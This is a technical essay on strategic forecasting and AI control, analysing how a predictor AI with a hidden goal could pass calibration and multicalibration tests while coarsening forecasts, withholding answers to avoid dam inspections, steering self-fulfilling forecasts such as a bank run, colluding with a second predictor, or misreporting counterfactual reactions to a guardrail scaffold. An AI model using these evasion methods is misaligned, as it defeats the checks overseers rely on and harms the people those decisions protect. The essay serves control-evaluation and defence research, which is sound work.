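With two true probabilities, as in the approval example, one can read the answer off a graph. The payoff û(f) is 1 for forecasts up to 10% and 0 above that. Between 2% and 30%, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff is flat at 1 up to 10%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 30%. Its height at the average risk of 13.2% is 1 − 0.032/0.20 = 0.84, the share of approvals found above.

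The proof of the upper limit has two cases. In the first, the expert always passes. The decision-maker responds to each forecast, events follow at the announced rates, and the expert earns the average of û over the forecasts it used. These forecasts form a contraction, so the average cannot exceed the maximum over contractions. In the second, harder case, the expert sometimes fails on purpose. It might use the failing periods to offset passing periods that favour it more than calibration would otherwise allow. Jain and Perchet show that any such gain is at most proportional to the number of failures. If the penalty c is greater than (1 + √2)L, where L measures the largest payoff at stake, failing loses the expert more than it gains.

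For the other half, the expert takes the best contraction and applies the corresponding rule in every period. In the approval example, the expert says 10% when the risk is 2%. When the risk is 30%, the expert says 10% with probability 0.6 and 30% otherwise. In the long run, this yields the right mixture.

The rule depends only on the current case, so a predictor with no memory between questions, such as the Scientist AI, could follow it without managing its record over thousands of answers. It would need to know roughly how common each level of risk is and where the reader's threshold lies, and it would need a way to pick three fifths of the risky cases. Without a source of randomness, it could base that choice on an irrelevant detail of the question, such as the spelling of a file name.

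*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for finding the predictor that best serves a sender's interests among those that meet a condition called decision calibration. Roughly, this condition requires forecasts to be right on average over the cases in which a given reader would take a given action. The predictor learns from data, so its designer does not have to start with the true probabilities.

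### How much rests on the assumptions

The theorem requires a stationary and ergodic process, meaning that the statistical pattern of events does not drift and can be learned from a long enough record. It also assumes finitely many true probabilities, and error margins that shrink slowly enough for honest experts to pass almost always. Jain and Perchet prove a version of the limit on what calibrated forecasts can look like for any process, stationary or not, if the expert uses finitely many forecast values. They leave open what the best calibrated strategy is in that general setting.

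The high penalty is more debatable. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, make the penalty adjustable and replace the trusting reader with one who reasons about the sender's motives. In one of their examples, a quarter of products are good, and the seller knows whether a given product is one of them. A good product is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one −1, so the buyer needs at least a 50% chance that the product is good. The seller wants a sale either way, and incurs a penalty of λ times the gap between the probability it announces and the actual share of good products among those given that probability.

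If λ is zero, the buyer ignores everything the seller says and buys nothing. If λ is 1, then in the seller's best equilibrium, it announces 50% for all the good products and a third of the bad ones. The buyer then buys half of the products with this announcement, or a quarter of all products. If λ is 2, the buyer buys every product with this announcement, so the seller sells half of its products, as many as it could by committing in advance. An honest seller would sell only the good quarter.

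For sales problems of this kind, and for a standard class of distance measures, the seller's best equilibrium payoff rises or stays the same as the penalty for false probabilities increases. A heavier penalty makes a biased forecaster more believable, which benefits the forecaster. Guo and Shmaya contrast this with earlier models in which the sender must name the actual state of the world. In those models, a heavy penalty for lying forces the sender to reveal everything, whereas a sender that can answer with a probability can withhold information without lying.

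Calibration checks still belong in a set of safeguards, because without them a predictor could report 2% for an action with a 30% risk. But making the checks stricter will not stop a predictor from coarsening its forecasts.

Readers also might not enforce the penalty. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 houses in Cook County, Illinois, that the property site Redfin labelled "hot homes" in March 2018. The label meant at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks, but only 53.1% of the houses had one.

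Jain and Perchet also drop the assumption of a trusting reader, which might seem the weakest because people learn from experience. They consider a decision-maker who doesn't test the forecasts but learns, for each forecast, which action has worked best. The expert can always do at least as well against this learner as against the test, and sometimes better.

In one example, there are two forecasts, "low" and "high", and true probabilities of 20% and 80%. For the first half of the game, the expert uses the labels honestly, and the learner settles on suitable actions. Then the expert swaps the labels. The learner's averages still mostly reflect the old meanings, and as they slowly shift, the learner moves to actions that benefit the expert but don't suit the current probabilities. The expert's average payoff rises to about 2.55, from 2, the most it could get under the calibration test. If a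 control evaluation had ended halfway through, the expert would have appeared honest.

They also prove that a reader who takes calibrated forecasts at face value has no regret in the long run, meaning that no other fixed response to any given forecast would have done better. The company in the approval example has no regret in this sense, because approving and blocking are equally good when the true probability is 10%. It made the best use of the forecasts it received, but better forecasts were possible.

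### When silence gives a forecaster away

A predictor with a hidden goal can also get answers withheld by distorting the risk estimates that the guardrail uses. The economics of disclosure gives a reason to think that withholding answers would not help the predictor much.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but cannot lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best to state the true number.

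Economists call this *unravelling*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes it for many firms. The firm with the best news discloses it, so silence now implies less than the best news, and the firm with the second-best news has a reason to disclose too. This continues until every firm has disclosed.

The argument requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar full-disclosure result and points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the buyer can take in only some of the seller's facts, there is an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. Someone who reads a short explanation from a predictor is in a similar position. Every statement in it may be true, and the reader expects some selection because no explanation could include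 everything.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers hold back information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. His best-known explanation is that the manager may have nothing to disclose, so investors cannot tell ignorance from concealment. A small chance of ignorance provides a lot of cover. Suppose that a firm's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that the manager is uninformed with probability q. Managers who know that the value is below a threshold t stay silent, and investors value silent firms at t, where

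t = √q / (1 + √q).

If q is zero, t is zero and everyone discloses. If q is 4%, t is one sixth. A fifth of managers are silent, and four out of five of the silent managers are hiding bad news.

Predictors will have many innocent reasons for withholding answers, because a guardrail that never withheld an honest answer would be useless. Suppose 60 dams have a 2% risk of a serious fault and 40 have a 30% risk. An honest system withholds 20 answers for reasons unrelated to the risk, 12 about the safer dams and 8 about the riskier ones. The ministry orders an extra inspection wherever it puts the risk at 20% or more. The average risk of the 20 dams without answers is 13.2%, so the ministry leaves them on the regular schedule.

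A predictor with the goal of preventing inspections could make the system withhold 13 more answers, all about riskier dams, which would raise the average risk among the dams without answers to 19.8%. Even a ministry that knew all these figures would have no reason to inspect those dams as a group. If the ministry assumed that every answer was withheld for innocent reasons, the predictor could hide all 32 of the riskier dams that an honest system would have reported. If no answers were withheld for innocent reasons, a suspicious ministry would infer a 30% risk from each missing answer and inspect the dam.

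A comparison with an honest baseline would show 33 or 52 withheld answers instead of 20. Checking a sample of the withheld answers would also help, but perhaps less than expected. In a model based on Dye's, Schaefer (2022) finds that a higher chance of leaks makes it harder for managers to hide what they know, but they gain more when they succeed, because investors think better of firms about which nothing has leaked. By analogy, ministries might worry less about withheld answers that an audit had not exposed.

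Hidden goals weaken unravelling in another way. Grossman's buyers know that the seller wants a high price, so they know that the worst case is the lowest possible number of apples. People who do not know a predictor's goal cannot tell whether its silence about a dam conceals a high risk or a low one. They can still adopt a cautious rule, such as inspecting every dam that has no forecast, but they have to base it on the consequences of being wrong rather than on the predictor's motives.

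### What the models leave out

These calibration results all concern long-run frequencies and average payoffs. A predictor's hidden goal might instead depend on a single answer. Changing one forecast out of T moves the total in the calibration test by at most 2/T, which is about 0.004 for a ministry that asks 480 questions a year. The predictor could report a 2% risk for one dam whose risk is 90%, and its calibration error would stay well within any practical margin. The theorem does not limit such a deviation, so a control evaluation has to include stand-ins that answer almost every question honestly.

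The decision-maker in the forecasting game also sees every outcome, whatever action it takes. Real organizations often don't find out what a blocked action would have done. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) studies a person who learns from past signals and outcomes when their own actions affect which ones are recorded. If the company in the approval example recorded outcomes only for approved actions, the limit of 84 approvals would still hold, because it depends on the approved group. But a predictor could get a harmless action blocked by reporting a risk of 90%, and no recorded outcome would contradict the report.

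The decision-maker also has no information besides the forecasts. A company that could sort its actions into types, or ask a second forecaster, might notice that the actions rated "10%" fall into two very different groups. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make truthful forecasting the expert's best strategy.

Finally, the forecasting game assumes that neither the forecast nor the decision changes how likely the events are. This is reasonable for rain, but not for a startup's success, because investors who read the forecast may change whether they fund it.

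## Formal results: forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is performative if releasing it changes the probability of the event it describes. For a yes-or-no event, f(p) is the probability of the event after the system releases the forecast p. If forecasts have no influence on the event, f is constant. A forecast p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is correct once people have read it and reacted.

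In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people's reactions can defeat them (recounted in Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent forecasts can exist. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that the argument needs only a continuous f. For a yes-or-no event, the resulting probability cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

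The argument fails when the reaction to a forecast changes suddenly at some threshold. The talk *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example that we can read as a government imposing a lockdown whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds 50%. Any forecast above 50% leads to a lockdown and a true probability of 25%, while any other forecast leads to no lockdown and a true probability of 80%, so no single forecast can be right.

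### The bank run

Other events have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

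The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once released. A forecast between 10% and 60% leaves the risk slightly lower than announced, and one between 60% and 90% leaves it slightly higher.

| Forecast released | Resulting risk of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
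| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

As in the startup example, two accurate forecasts (here 10% and 90%) have the same expected score. Both earn 0.82 on the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score that Oesterheld and colleagues use. A predictor with a hidden goal for the bank can choose between them and so move the risk by 80 percentage points. This kind of influence works on a single question, unlike coarsening, which requires many cases to merge.

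The predictor has to know how readers will react. Oesterheld and colleagues assume it knows f and that the people consulting it do not.

### A good score as a goal

The forecast with the best score in the table isn't self-consistent. A predictor that optimizes only its score would announce that a bank run is certain, and the announcement would raise the risk to 94.6%. It would do this without having any goal concerning banks, because near-certain events are easier to score well on than uncertain ones, and its forecast can make a run nearly certain.

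Developers could produce such a predictor without training it on the effects of its answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. The predictor might search for the answer with the best expected score, or market competition might favour systems that perform well in use. A predictor trained on historical data, which its answers could not affect, might also learn to pursue accuracy and continue to do so when its answers can affect outcomes.

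Oesterheld and colleagues prove that seeking the best score almost always conflicts with self-consistency. They assume a smooth scoring rule that is strictly proper, meaning that for any fixed belief, only reporting that belief maximizes the expected score. If f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability one, no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best score.

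The Brier score shows why. With f(p) in place of the fixed probability q, the earlier formula for its expected value becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, and a small change in p hardly affects it. The second term changes at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′ is the slope of f. Unless the forecast is exactly 50% or the slope is zero there, the predictor can improve its score by shifting the forecast a little. If its best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, that forecast satisfies

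p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The error is therefore at most half the largest slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this bound also holds when the best forecast is 0 or 1. Suppose the self-consistent forecast for some event is 70%, and raising the forecast by ten points raises the probability by two. The bound allows an error of up to ten points. The best-scoring forecast is 76.7%, which produces a probability of 71.3%, so the actual error is about five points. This improves the predictor's expected score only from 0.210 to 0.207, but a predictor that optimizes only its score has no reason to forgo the gain.

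A better scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, anyone who knows a limit on the slope of f can design a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Under such a rule, the penalty for the same error varies enormously across probabilities, so a model trained on it might forecast well near two thirds and poorly near one half. The rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given maximum slope.

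Training can remove the preference if each update treats the observed outcomes as fixed. Developers would release a forecast, record how often the event follows, and train the next forecast to match that frequency, ignoring how the new forecast will change it. In the bank example, repeating these steps from a first forecast of 50% leads to 10%, and starting from 70% leads to 90%. Whoever sets the first forecast therefore determines the final one, perhaps without realizing it, even though the predictor has no goal that favors either outcome.

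### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo shows that developers can also find accurate performative forecasts efficiently. They release forecasts, observe the outcomes and build a predictor that is calibrated overall and within chosen subgroups. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. The method works even if f jumps, because the predictor may randomize.

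In the Covid example, a predictor could announce 50% on about 46% of occasions and 51% on the rest. High case numbers would follow a 50% forecast 80% of the time and a 51% forecast 25% of the time, so they would follow about half of all the forecasts. A test that treats 50% and 51% as nearly the same forecast would therefore find nothing wrong. A predictor with a hidden goal could decide which occasions led to a lockdown, as long as it kept the proportions right in every subgroup tested.

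Perdomo also proves that a predictor can pass all tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst expected score of any available predictor. For example, investors in a group of startups might follow the forecasts so closely that each company succeeds with exactly the announced probability. A predictor that announces 50% for every company is then correct every time, in every subgroup, but half the companies fail and its expected Brier score is 0.25. It would have earned a perfect score by announcing 100% for every company, which would have made them all succeed, or 0%, which would have made them all fail.

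A good calibration record also cannot show how much a predictor has influenced events, because an excellent forecaster with no influence could have the same record.

### Forecasts for each possible action

People can sometimes avoid performative questions. The government in the Covid example could ask for two forecasts, one assuming a lockdown and one assuming none. The correct answers are 25% and 80%, and they stay correct whichever policy the government chooses.

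*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist, if one knows only which variables can affect which others. The guarantee holds if and only if the action, or whatever else the forecast is conditional on, cuts off every connection between the forecast and the outcome. This condition fails if a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home without a lockdown. The condition would be hard to meet in the bank example, where the "action" is the combined behaviour of thousands of depositors.

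Even where the condition holds, the predictor can influence which action people choose. Hudson retells a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker has two actions and takes the one with the higher forecast probability of success. The true probabilities are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so scores closer to zero are better.

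If it reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the predictor expects a score of ln 0.5 = −0.693. If it reports 20% for the first action and 25% for the second, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie improves the score, because failure of the second action is easier to predict, but halves the chance of success. It goes undetected because nobody takes the first action and the forecast for the second is correct. A predictor whose hidden goal is to promote the second action could give these same answers and earn a better score for doing so.

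Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule solves this problem for a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike. A rule that favours some outcomes can work, but someone has to specify how good each outcome is. Boeken and colleagues proved a related impossibility result for more general reactions to forecasts. For some of these reactions, the predictor gains by misreporting its forecast even for the action that people take.

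Hudson illustrates this with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No self-consistent forecast exists, and ordinary training would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold.

A predictor that minimizes its expected Brier score forecasts exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected score is 0.13. With a forecast just above 70%, extra care would save most of them, but the expected score would be worse, at about 0.41.

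Asking for conditional forecasts does not protect these patients. The score-seeking predictor reports a 90% risk without extra care and, say, 95% with it. Doctors therefore withhold the extra care, and the predictor's expected score is 0.09 (lower is better). If it had honestly reported a 20% risk with extra care, doctors would have given the care and its expected score would have been 0.16.

### Changing the reward

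Hudson's remedy is to use two or more predictors and reward each for being more accurate than the others. For the action taken, each predictor's score is

its own ordinary score − the average ordinary score of the other predictors.

If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, all the scores rise together and the advantage cancels out. The decision-maker judges each action only by its most favourable forecast, then takes the action for which that forecast is best.

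Suppose predictors A and B face the two-action example. If both are honest, both score zero. If A alone reports 20% for the first action, the decision-maker still takes that action because of B's honest 50%, and A scores −0.22. If both report 20%, the decision-maker takes the second action and both score zero. But this is not an equilibrium, because either predictor could switch to 50%, which would lead the decision-maker to take the first action, and score +0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. In a toy training experiment, the method could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

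The theorem assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities, care only about their scores and do not collude. In the example, A and B each scored zero when both lied, the same as if both had been honest. Two predictors that share a hidden goal, as copies from one training run might, can therefore lie together without lowering their scores.

A single predictor with a hidden goal can also defeat the scheme if it accepts a bad score. Suppose A claims a 90% chance of success for the second action. This is now the most favourable forecast, so the decision-maker takes that action. A's expected score is −1.19, but the decision-maker acts before anyone sees the score. Averaging the forecasts would weaken this attack but not rule it out. The red team should therefore try both a colluding pair and a single stand-in that is indifferent to its score.

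Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies for a single predictor. The first rewards the predictor according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. If success in the two-action example is worth one point and failure nothing, honest forecasts earn 0.5 points on average and the lie earns 0.25. An accuracy bonus smaller than that 0.25-point difference therefore cannot make the lie worthwhile. The decision-maker must be able to value every outcome and must know a minimum gap in value between any two actions.

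Their second remedy subtracts the part of the score that reflects how unpredictable the event was. For the Brier score, this leaves only the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. The evaluator has to estimate that difference from at least two observations for each action taken, which may be possible for a hospital but not for a single bank run. The method removes the reward for choosing events that are easy to predict, but a false forecast about an action that nobody takes still doesn't lower the predictor's score. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% would all score the same, so the predictor could choose whichever one served a hidden goal.

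Decision-makers could test every conditional forecast by sometimes choosing actions at random and giving more weight to results from actions they rarely choose. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking sufficiently bad actions. For example, an intensive-care unit would have to withhold effective care from some patients.

Boutilier addressed the case closest to a hidden goal, in which the expert has its own interest in the decision. The decision-maker adds a payment that offsets this interest, so honesty becomes the expert's best choice. But the method assumes that the decision-maker fully knows the expert's interests, which is not true when the expert has a hidden goal.

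### Leaving the choice to audited code

All these schemes score predictors on events that their own answers may have affected. Training on such scores would break the rules of consequence-invariant training. In LawZero's design, the predictor instead estimates the effect of each possible release, and the scaffold chooses among them.

For a candidate forecast q, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely the event would be if the system released q. If the answer is also q, the forecast is self-consistent. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses among them with its audited rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none are, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the one that comes closest. The guardrail may still withhold the result.

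With an honest predictor, this works well in the bank example. If the harm event is the run itself, the scaffold finds 10%, 60% and 90% and chooses 10%. If the risk would be 20% with nothing published in the newspaper, releasing the 10% forecast lowers the risk, so the guardrail allows the release.

A stand-in that wants the bank to fail could claim that the risk is 90% whatever the newspaper publishes, and also 90% if it publishes nothing. Only the 90% forecast then appears self-consistent. The guardrail calculates an excess log-odds of zero and releases it. Depositors read the forecast and the risk really does become 90%, so the outcome seems to confirm what the stand-in said. Its false claims all concern silence and the forecasts that the scaffold did not release. The true excess log-odds is

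ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.58.

The audited rule prevents the predictor from openly choosing among self-consistent forecasts, but the predictor can still choose indirectly by misrepresenting how readers would react. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This should help an honest predictor learn how people react, but it would not stop one with a hidden goal from lying about cases relevant to that goal.

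In another example from the paper, a position on a line moves one step right or left at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is self-consistent. A predictor with the goal of moving the position from 0 to 50 could keep forecasting 75% and would get it there in about 100 steps on average. It could then keep the position near 50 by forecasting 25% whenever it was too far right and 75% whenever it was too far left. All these forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

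Bengio and colleagues use the example to illustrate consequence-invariance, which they define formally as a kind of symmetry. A predictor with this symmetry has to treat the left and right sides of the line as mirror images, so it cannot steer towards position 50 from both sides. It could still steer towards position 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has the symmetry. They also require the training process to respect it, but do not expect every trained predictor to have it.

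### Readers and questions for the test

An evaluation can expose this kind of influence only if the recipients' reactions can change the outcome. The experimental design described earlier cannot detect it, because researchers fix both the recommendations and the outcomes beforehand. For the bank, the test needs simulated depositors who read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw, and whose withdrawals can make the bank fail. Their reactions have to be realistic, because the shape of f determines which self-consistent forecasts exist.

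The evaluator also has to include questions with more than one self-consistent answer. If every question had only one, a stand-in would have to be inaccurate to influence the outcome, and the predictor would look easier to monitor than it is. Some questions, like the one about intensive-care patients, should have no self-consistent answer, because the scaffold then uses a different rule that a stand-in might exploit. Repeated questions with many self-consistent answers, like those about the position on a line, would show whether small choices add up.

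When a question has several self-consistent answers, accuracy alone doesn't determine the honest baseline. With an honest predictor, the released forecast could be 10% or 90%, depending on the scaffold's rule. The evaluator can set the baseline in advance by applying the rule to the simulation's true f and taking the resulting forecast. In the bank example the baseline would be 10%, and a few dozen runs would be enough to detect a stand-in that got 90% released.

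The evaluator should also record what the predictor predicts would happen if the scaffold released nothing or released a different forecast. In a simulation, the evaluator can restart from the same point, release nothing or one of those other forecasts, and compare the result with the prediction. The stand-in in the bank example would fail this check because it gave a 90% risk under silence, while the simulated depositors would produce a 20% risk.

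## Formal results: which tests a strategic forecaster can pass

A calibration test allows coarsening, and even a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass it. The theorems about ignorant forecasters show what a tester needs to catch them. Some of the tests that catch them also limit how far a well-informed predictor can coarsen its forecasts.

### Passing without knowledge

One very weak test compares the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes how to pass it. The forecaster keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the number of rainy days so far. It forecasts 100% when the total is negative, 0% when it is positive and 50% when it is zero. Whatever the weather, the total stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast is off by at most half a percentage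 point.

Calibration is harder because the test checks each forecast value separately. A forecaster with a predictable rule would fail badly if it rained on exactly the days when the forecast was below 50%. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can avoid this by randomizing, provided that the weather doesn't depend on that day's random draw. It may still depend on all earlier forecasts.

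Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof using a game against a rainmaker who chooses the weather each day. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could work out each day's chance of rain and announce it to the nearest 10%. For example, it would say 70% when the chance was between 65% and 75%, and over enough such days, it would very probably rain on between 60% and 80% of them. So for every strategy the rainmaker might use, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the calibration error within ten points.

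With a fixed list of forecasts and a fixed number of days, the game is finite, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that one randomized strategy does equally well against every rainmaker, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which one it faces. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and a million days for one percentage point. The proof does not construct the strategy, but others have found simple procedures. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true".

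### Stricter tests of the record

A tester can look for patterns that calibration misses. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives an example in which two wet days always alternate with two dry days, and a forecaster forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But it always rains after two dry days, so a rule that checks only those days exposes the forecaster.

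Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such rules in the long run, including every rule a computer could carry out. It does this by learning from the record. In the example, it would have to start forecasting rain after two dry days.

Sandroni's 2003 theorem covers much more than calibration. It applies to any test that gives a result after a fixed number of periods and that, whatever the true process is, has at least a 1 − ε probability of passing a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can also pass it with probability 1 − ε, on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof is again a minimax argument.

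Olszewski and Sandroni removed the fixed deadline. They show that no test has all of these properties:

- It rarely rejects a forecaster who announces the true probabilities.
- It uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made.
- An ignorant forecaster who knows the test cannot be almost sure of passing.

Any two of them are possible together. For example, a test that fails everybody has the last two.

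The forecaster has to know the test, or at least the odds that the tester will choose each of several tests. Otherwise, no strategy guarantees it any chance of passing whichever test the tester uses. This is a reason to keep some checks on a deployed predictor secret, but a control evaluation should not assume that they stay secret.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster fails

One solution is to demand more than a series of forecasts. The test in *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to state in advance what it would forecast after every possible history. The tester can then reject the forecaster partly because of its forecasts for histories that never happened. Human experts could hardly supply all these forecasts, but an AI predictor is a program, so an evaluator can run a copy on invented histories.

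The practical value is limited. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that for any finite list of candidate processes, an ignorant forecaster can be almost sure of passing if a process on the list generates the data. Foster and Vohra add that a related test, which must reject within finite time, may need an extremely long record to do so.

A tester with prior beliefs can do better. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that under general conditions, a likelihood test can separate informed from uninformed experts with high probability according to those beliefs. But the test rejects informed experts when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself.

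Limits on computing power also make it harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass some tests. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a test in which the outcomes, read as binary digits, may encode a large number followed by its prime factors. If they do, the test fails any forecaster that, once the number was known, gave the correct factors a probability below ε. A forecaster that knows the true process fails with probability below ε, because it fails only if an outcome it considered that unlikely occurs. An ignorant forecaster that could pass on every sequence would have to give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor the number by drawing random guesses from the forecasts, and would need about 100 guesses if ε is 1%. No known method lets ordinary computers factor large numbers efficiently, so such a forecaster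 is implausible. Limits on computing power don't prevent ignorant forecasters from passing ordinary calibration tests, because simple procedures can pass them.

A second expert changes the problem more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true process, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time. The test in effect compares the probabilities that the two experts gave to what actually happened. Suppose each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. One expert knows this and the other always says 50%. The informed expert's advantage in log-likelihood grows by an average of

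0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

per day, so after about 24 days the record typically favours that expert by 100 to 1.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called *cross-calibration*. The tester groups the days by the combination of forecasts, such as "A said 70% and B said 40%", and checks whether each forecaster is calibrated within each group. An informed expert always passes, whatever the others do, while false experts fail for all but a topologically small set of true processes. If no expert is informed, a similar test still ensures that at least one false expert can't be sure of passing, but it also fails some informed experts.

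### Having knowledge and using it for a goal

These theorems are about whether a forecaster knows anything. In a control evaluation, evaluators assume that the predictor is knowledgeable and study what it could do with its knowledge, so the predictor they are worried about may pass a test that detects ignorance.

In the approval example, the likelihood comparison favours the coarsening predictor over an ignorant rival that always reports the average risk. The margin is about 0.019 per action, which typically gives odds of 100 to 1 after about 240 actions. The company would correctly conclude that the predictor is better informed than the rival, and might adopt it for that reason.

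An ignorant forecaster can have a goal too, but it is less able to achieve it. Jain and Perchet show that if events follow an unknown Markov chain of a standard kind, an ignorant forecaster can guarantee itself roughly what it would earn by always announcing the long-run average. In the approval example, always announcing that average would get no actions approved.

### Calibration within groups

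A tester who wants to limit coarsening can require calibration within many groups of cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2018 and called it *multicalibration*. The tester chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires that approximately

P(event happens | forecast = f, case belongs to G) = f

for every group G in the collection and every forecast f in use.

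Suppose the risky actions in the approval example are exactly those that change a live database. The company checks only database actions with a forecast of 10% and finds that 30% of them caused harm. About 21 such actions are enough to bring the gap to two standard errors. The company would have them after about 90 proposals, whereas a test using the overall Brier score would have needed about 1,200 proposals.

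Real features are less reliable. The next table shows the most a predictor can get approved while staying calibrated within each of two groups, the actions a feature marks as risky and those it does not. A feature with 80% accuracy marks 80% of the risky actions and 20% of the safer ones. All other figures are per hundred proposals.

| Accuracy of the feature | Actions approved | Risky actions among them | Expected harms |
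|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (no information) | 84 | 24 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 72.8 | 12.8 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 66.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 1.2 |

With the 80% feature, the predictor can report 6% for all 56 unmarked actions, which include eight risky ones. It can hide another 4.8 risky actions among the 44 marked ones. It can do this because it has information about the actions that the feature doesn't capture. Adding groups helps only if they capture more of that information, which is hard when the predictor has much more of it than its overseers. Group checks are also weak when forecasts bring about their own outcomes, as with the startup investors in Perdomo's example.

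*Outcome indistinguishability*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021, expresses a similar idea through simulated outcomes. For each case x with forecast f, let y be the real outcome, and let ỹ be an artificial outcome that equals 1 with probability f. For every test A in a chosen collection, the requirement is

|P(A(x, f, y) = 1) − P(A(x, f, ỹ) = 1)| ≤ ε.

If the forecasts are good, the tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. One test outputs 1 when an action changes a database, has a forecast of 10%, and is followed by harm. With the coarsening predictor, it outputs 1 for 7.2% of all actions in reality but only 2.4% in the simulation.

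Tests that use only the case, the forecast and the outcome are about as strong as multicalibration. Stronger tests can also query the predictor about other cases or inspect its code. In every version, the tolerance ε applies to the whole population of cases, so if ε is 1%, the predictor can give arbitrarily false forecasts for any group that makes up less than 1% of cases.

### Comparison with a trusted forecaster

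Another predictor's forecasts can also serve as a feature. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that cross-calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration and provide statistical tests for it, which they apply to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. In the approval example, a weaker but trusted model that tells risky actions from safer ones with 80% accuracy would limit the predictor as much as the 80% feature does.

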